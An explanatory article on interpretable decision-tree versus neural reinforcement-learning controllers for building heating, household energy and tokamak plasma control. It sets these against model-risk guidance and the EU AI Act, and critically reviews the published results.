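Bank supervisors call the danger of relying on a wrong or misused model "model risk". In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance asking banks to have qualified people who hadn't built a model challenge it. They were to check whether its design made sense, compare its predictions with actual outcomes and keep monitoring it. The guidance also asked for documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it works and its limits. A small tree makes it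 much easier to check the design and write the documentation, but the guidance didn't prescribe any type of model, and a readable one still needed testing against outcomes.

The EU's AI Act doesn't require a readable model either. It imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many AI-based medical devices and systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness. Trading systems are not on its list of high-risk uses. After a postponement, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

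Two of these duties relate to readability. The developer must make the system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it properly, and must supply instructions that describe its accuracy and known risks. The developer must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, guard against trusting it too readily, override its decisions and stop it.

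A neural network could meet these requirements with good documentation, suitable tools for interpreting its output and a way to switch it off, while a tree with 1,000 leaves might not meet them if its users couldn't understand it. The apartment-price experiments suggest that giving the person in charge a small tree wouldn't be enough on its own.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a listed high-risk system, such as one for credit, seriously affects them. They can ask about the system's role and the main elements of the decision. US law entitles people who are refused credit to the specific reasons. A lender using a decision tree could send the applicant the path that led to the refusal, leaving out any tests that made no difference.

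## How far has the idea been carried in industrial plants and fusion?

Researchers have taken tree policies furthest in buildings. One team, working only in simulation, extracted decision trees for heating, checked their leaves against two safety rules and corrected the leaves that failed. Another team used a learned tree to manage energy on real household circuits. Neural policies have controlled fusion plasmas on several machines. Fusion is a motivating example for tree policies too, but there seems to be no published test of one on a plasma.

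### Why heating systems suit trees

A heating controller usually works with a few easily understood quantities. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder, 2025) controls a simulated heat pump using only four: the hour, the room temperature, the outside temperature and the lowest comfortable temperature. Many controllers already consist of rules, such as "heat to 21 degrees from seven in the morning", so an engineer who has to approve a new tree can compare it with the old rules. Heating is also slow, so if the controller acts every 15 minutes, someone has time to notice a strange setting and change it.

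According to Van Puyvelde and colleagues, energy companies have been slow to adopt neural controllers because the companies are responsible for what their products do, and customers may ask for reasons. One of the three researchers works for Daikin, a heat pump maker that funded the research. The researchers distilled a neural policy into trees with 3, 7, 15 or 31 tests. A full tree with seven tests has three on every path. Their method instead adds tests one at a time, always at the leaf that differs most from the neural policy, so complicated situations get longer paths than simple ones. In a simulated two-week trial, these uneven trees came closer to the neural policy's reward than full trees of the same size, if they had enough tests.

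Buildings don't need trees, though. *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control* (Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier neural policy that controlled the heating in a real office for three months and used 16.6 to 18.2 per cent less heat than a rule-based controller. Simple limits can also constrain a network's actions. In *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the network only nudges the thermostat setting, the software keeps that setting within a comfortable range, and the existing control loop operates the heating plant. The network can still waste energy within those limits.

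Some building research uses trees only to explain neural policies. *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (2026) draws trees that show when a neural policy charges a battery, discharges it or leaves it idle. As long as the network makes the decisions, such a tree has the weaknesses of any post-hoc explanation.

### Checking the leaves of a heating controller

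*Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (An, Ding and Du, 2024) began with a controller that uses a neural network to predict the room temperature under 1,000 random sequences of thermostat settings for the next 20 steps. The controller applies the first setting of the best sequence, then repeats the process at the next step. Because the sequences are random, it can act differently in identical conditions. In one simulated situation, it had a more than 10 per cent chance each of choosing 15 °C and 22 °C.

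They replaced this planner with a tree as follows:

1. Take conditions recorded in the building, such as the outside temperature, the sunshine and the number of people, and vary them slightly at random.
2. Run the planner repeatedly for each set of conditions and keep the setting it chooses most often.
3. Fit a tree to these examples with CART.
4. Check the leaves and correct those that break a rule.

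Starting from recorded conditions saves time, because covering every combination of five variables with 20 values each would take 3.2 million examples and about 444 hours of computing. But a tree trained this way learns little about weather that is missing from the records, so the fourth step matters more.

The comfortable range in winter is 20 to 23.5 °C. One rule requires the thermostat setting to be above the room temperature when the room is colder than this, and the other requires it to be below the room temperature when the room is too warm. For rooms within the range, An and colleagues estimated how often the temperature would stay there. The table shows the results for one simulated building in the January weather of two American cities. CLUE is an earlier planning method by some of the same researchers.

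| | Pittsburgh | Tucson |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the tree | 1,199 | 3,291 |
| Leaves | 599 | 1,646 |
| Leaves corrected because they failed a cold room | 0 | 88 |
| Leaves corrected because they failed a warm room | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated chance of staying comfortable | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| Monthly saving over the default controller, tree | 149.6 kWh | 71.8 kWh |
| Monthly saving over the default controller, CLUE | 129.6 kWh | 32.5 kWh |

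In the decision tree for Tucson, 88 leaves would have set the thermostat too low in a room already too cold. An and colleagues changed the setting in each of these leaves to the middle of the comfortable range and left the rest of the tree unchanged.

The check may miss some leaves that break the rule. The text describes checking every leaf that an uncomfortable temperature can reach, but the printed algorithm examines only leaves that lie entirely outside the comfortable range. Suppose a leaf covers room temperatures from 19.5 to 20.5 °C and sets the thermostat to 19. At 19.8 °C the room is too cold, so the leaf breaks the rule, but the algorithm would skip it because part of its range is comfortable. Testing the uncomfortable part of every leaf would catch such cases.

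The two rules also guarantee only that the thermostat signals for a change in the right direction. Whether the room warms up depends on the boiler and the weather. The estimated chance of staying comfortable takes the weather into account, but it relies on the learned temperature model and covers only the next step. An and colleagues argue that checking one step is equivalent to checking any number of steps, because every failure must happen in some step. This argument holds for whether a failure can happen, but not for how likely it is. If each 15-minute step carried an independent risk of 5.4 per cent, the room would have only a 33 per cent chance (0.946²⁰) of staying comfortable for five hours. Real steps aren't independent, so the true figure could be quite different.

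#### What the tree saved

An and colleagues report that the tree's energy savings were 68.4 per cent larger than CLUE's, averaging the percentages for the two cities. The Tucson percentage is very high because CLUE saved so little there. If we add the two cities' savings together, the tree saved 221.4 kWh, 37 per cent more than CLUE's 162.1 kWh. In Pittsburgh the tree used about 5 kWh a day less than the default controller, in a building of 463 square metres. Comfort also improved by 14.8 per cent on average compared with CLUE.

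Reading the Tucson tree at ten seconds per leaf would take more than four and a half hours, so checking it is a job for software. The tree probably didn't need to be so large. An and colleagues set no limit on its depth, and they found that performance stopped improving after about 100 examples, although the trees kept growing. A tree that CART fits to 100 examples has at most 100 leaves. They didn't report how well a tree limited to 16 leaves would perform, which is the result a building engineer would most want to see.

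### A learned tree on real circuits

*TreeC* (Ruddick, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues, 2023), from the same university group as the 2024 household trial, produces decision-tree policies without reinforcement learning. A search program proposes many trees, simulates each one on past data, and moves towards those that do best. Ruddick and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated electricity grid, scoring each controller by the energy it lost and the limits it broke, so lower is better. The tree scored 19.2 and a reinforcement-learning policy scored 16.2. Model predictive control, which computes the best plan from a model of the system, carries out the first step and then plans again, scored 14.4.

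The 2024 trial tested the method on real equipment. Ruddick and colleagues built four copies of a house's electrical circuit, each with solar panels, a battery and a grid connection. Electric heaters controlled by dimmers simulated the household's appliances and car charger, following recorded patterns of use. Model predictive control, the tree and a set of simple hand-written rules were within 0.6 per cent of each other in cost. The reinforcement-learning policy cost 25.5 per cent more.

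The tree also exceeded the limit on grid power the least, by 27.1 watt-hours in total, compared with 593.9 for reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement-learning policy was still learning during the trial, so we can't infer from this how a fully trained network would have done. A separate safety layer, which corrects actions that would break a limit, helped all the methods, though Ruddick and colleagues say it is still prone to errors.

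The learned tree saved almost nothing compared with the simple rules, though further simulations suggested that more representative training data would lower its costs. The trial is good evidence that a learned tree can run safely in a house. Until someone shows the lower costs on real equipment, however, it gives little reason to think that building the simulator the tree learns from is worth the effort.

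#### Larger plants

Siemens has worked on readable policies for larger plants. In *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (2018), Hein, Udluft and Runkler learned a model from recorded data and then searched for short formulas that controlled the model well. Their tests included the Industrial Benchmark, a simulator that Siemens researchers designed to include typical difficulties of industrial control, such as delayed effects and noise, without copying any particular plant. The policies were formulas rather than trees, but they were also meant to be readable.

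Ringer and Tokic's pruning method is also linked to Siemens, where Tokic works, but they leave its use in critical environments to future work. A chemical plant or a gas turbine has far more interacting parts than a house, so the results from buildings don't show that a small tree would be good enough for either.

### How a tokamak holds its plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles. Some coils create a field around the ring, and others position and shape the plasma. A plasma that is taller than it is wide keeps its heat better, but it is unstable. If it drifts slightly upwards, the field pushes it further up. If a 1 mm drift doubles every 2 milliseconds, it reaches 32 mm after 10 milliseconds. That is too fast for a person to step in, and even an automatic controller has time for only a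 few dozen decisions.

Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* that, in a series of 251 discharges (single runs of the machine), 95 ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma. Vertical drift caused 77 per cent of these disruptions. The drift can put severe forces on the machine and threaten its structure. EXL-50U belongs to the Chinese company ENN.

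Most tokamaks control the vertical position of the plasma with a PID controller, which sets the coil voltage from the present position error, the accumulated error, and how fast the error is changing. Three weights determine the rule, so it is shorter than almost any decision tree, and engineers know well how to analyse it. Readable control is therefore already normal in fusion, at least for this task.

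The shape of the plasma is harder to control. Conventional software first reconstructs the plasma's boundary from magnetic measurements, which takes 1 to 2 milliseconds, and PID controllers then set the coils. Engineers have to retune these controllers for different shapes (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025). Reinforcement learning can replace both steps with a single policy that maps measurements directly to coil commands.

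### Neural policies on real machines

Degrave and colleagues first showed this on the TCV tokamak in Switzerland, in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022). Their network read 92 measurements and sent voltages to 19 coils 10,000 times a second, according to *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023). It held plasmas in many shapes and, in one experiment, two separate plasmas at once. But it had significant drawbacks compared with conventional control, including lower accuracy, persistent errors and long training. Tracey and colleagues reduced all three and tested their improved policies on TCV.

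In 2024, Seo and colleagues published *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, based on experiments at DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. In a tearing instability, magnetic field lines break and reconnect, which lets heat escape and can end the discharge. Their policy adjusted the heating beams and the plasma's shape to keep the instability from appearing.

Subbotin and colleagues then used reinforcement learning for magnetic control on DIII-D. Their network read raw magnetic signals and commanded 18 coils every quarter of a millisecond. In the second series of experiments, it kept the plasma's shape within about 1.5 cm of the target and its centre within 1 cm. In an earlier discharge with more heating than the reference case, the centre stayed in place but the plasma's outer edge moved much closer to the wall, partly because the network used 15 per cent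 less total coil current.

#### EXL-50U

The policy of Xing and colleagues controls only the vertical position, with one voltage between −180 and 180 volts. They first compared it with PID in a simulation of a discharge that the network hadn't trained on. They also tried adding an integral term, which corrects persistent errors. For each controller, the table gives the time it took to get within 5 mm of the target and stay there for 20 milliseconds, an error score that gives later errors more weight, and the typical voltage.

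| Controller (simulation) | Time to settle | Error score | Coil voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 77 ms | 6.7 | 35.7 V |
| Neural policy | 10 ms | 14.1 | 24.4 V |
| Neural policy with integral term | 19 ms | 3.1 | 30.3 V |

The neural policy then controlled the real plasma in more than ten discharges. In seven of them, Xing and colleagues compared the last 100 milliseconds under PID with the next 100 under the network. Both usually kept the average error between 1 and 5 mm, and the network used less voltage every time. But PID always went first, so changes in the plasma over time could account for part of the difference. When the plasma current began to fall at the end of one discharge, the network's control became visibly worse.

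#### Planning in simulation

In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (October 2026), Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues trained a network to plan the start of a discharge on EAST, a Chinese tokamak, but ran it only in simulation. The network has to increase the current, enlarge the plasma and detach it from the inner wall, so that the magnetic field can carry the plasma's exhaust to a separate part of the chamber.

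In 1,024 test scenarios, the controller detached the plasma in 86 per cent of cases and kept it detached until the end in 58 per cent. Most failures were in scenarios with a target current above 300 kiloamperes, where the plasma stayed detached until the end in only 28 per cent of cases. The researchers say that the controller is accurate enough for planning but not for controlling a real plasma directly.

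### What could a tree do in a tokamak?

Papers on interpretable reinforcement learning do mention fusion. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control* (Cardenas-Cartagena, Falzari and colleagues, 2024) lists the TCV work among its examples of high-stakes decision-making, but tests its tree ensembles only on CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander. To judge whether a tree might control a plasma, we have to look at the tasks the neural networks perform.

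| Machine | Inputs | Outputs | Time between decisions | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCV | 92 measurements and the targets | 19 coil voltages | 0.1 ms | real plasma |
| DIII-D, shape control | 69 to 94 magnetic signals and the coil currents | 18 coil commands | 0.25 ms | real plasma |
| EXL-50U | vertical position, with an optional integral term | 1 coil voltage | 0.1 ms in simulation | real plasma |
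| EAST | 109 values | 9 coil commands and 1 for fuel | 1 ms | simulation only |

A small tree seems a poor fit for shape control. A tree with 16 leaves, each holding fixed commands, could choose among only 16 combinations of commands for the 18 coils. Trees also lose about half the return on simulated robots with only six joints.

The inputs are also a problem. A test such as "probe 31 reads above 0.2" means little on its own, because the plasma's position affects many probes at once. DIII-D's conventional vertical controller estimates the position from a weighted sum of probe readings. Engineers could make a tree's tests meaningful by giving it this estimate and the reconstructed plasma shape. But reconstructing the shape is the slow step that the neural policies were designed to avoid, and the tree would depend on the reconstruction's accuracy.

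Trees are very fast, but their speed is a limited advantage because the neural networks are already fast enough. The network on the DIII-D tokamak has layers of 132, 256 and 18 units, which require about 38,400 multiplications, and it finishes them well within its time limit of a quarter of a millisecond.

#### One variable and one voltage

EXL-50U's vertical control is much closer to what a tree can do. According to Xing and colleagues, the basic policy receives only the plasma's vertical position. Its network has four layers of 256 units and nearly 200,000 parameters, but a policy with one input and one output can be plotted as a curve. With the integral term as a second input, it could be plotted as a surface or a coloured map. Engineers could inspect the whole policy from such a plot without replacing the network.

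A tree would approximate that curve in steps, which is a problem in an unstable system. Suppose the plasma's displacement z grows by 10 per cent per step and the coil can move the plasma by up to 0.5 mm per step. A tree with one test could push down at full power whenever the plasma is above the middle and up otherwise. If z is positive, the next displacement is 1.1z − 0.5, which is less than z whenever z is below 5 mm. This proves that, in this model, plasma that starts within 5 mm of the middle stays within that range. But it keeps moving back and forth within half a millimetre of the middle, with the coil always at full power. A controller that pushed in proportion to the displacement would bring the plasma to rest and then use almost no power.

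Adding more leaves with gentler pushes would help, and so would putting a formula in each leaf. With formulas, the tree could choose between several PID controllers, such as one for steady current and one for falling current. Engineers could then read the tests in the tree and the weights in the formulas. Beyond 5 mm, though, no controller could save the plasma in this example, because even the strongest push is too weak.

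#### Slower decisions

Trees may suit slower decisions better. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) trains policies to control how fast different parts of the plasma rotate, with 20 milliseconds between decisions. That leaves time to calculate meaningful variables first. The choice of which experiments to attempt is slower still, and there Adishchev and colleagues found a readable rule for when their own network is likely to succeed. It will probably detach the plasma from the wall if

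target radius in cm > 0.20448 × target current in kA − 37.83.

The target radius has to be above about 23.5 cm at 300 kiloamperes and above 33.7 cm at 350. This single oblique test uses two familiar variables to describe when to use the network, which still does the controlling.

### The protections around the networks

Each of these neural policies had limited control of its machine. On EXL-50U, the network had control only during a set period of each discharge, and the normal control system then resumed control. On DIII-D, the network could take over partway through a discharge, so the team could test it at the end of other scientists' experiments. Its commands could only vary the voltage between zero and the power supply's maximum.

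DIII-D's operators could also leave the conventional vertical controller running at 20,000 decisions a second alongside the network. They kept it on at first. In one discharge they switched it off after three seconds, and the network held the plasma equally well until the end. In the EAST simulation, a conventional controller handled vertical stability throughout, and limits on the coil currents and their rates of change applied to all the network's actions.

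A small tree could decide when a network may take control and when it must return control to PID. The result on EXL-50U suggests a first rule, which is to return to PID if the plasma current is falling. Engineers could debate and test that rule without understanding the network. They would need to test it because Xing and colleagues didn't compare the two controllers while the current was falling, and PID might have done no better.

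Subbotin and colleagues propose something similar for future power plants. The range of plasmas used to train a network would define normal operation, and anything outside it would count as a failure and trigger the machine's protection systems. A tree could make those limits explicit, but it can test only quantities that the machine measures in real time. The training range on DIII-D included limits on the plasma's temperature, and the team says that such quantities are rarely available during a discharge.
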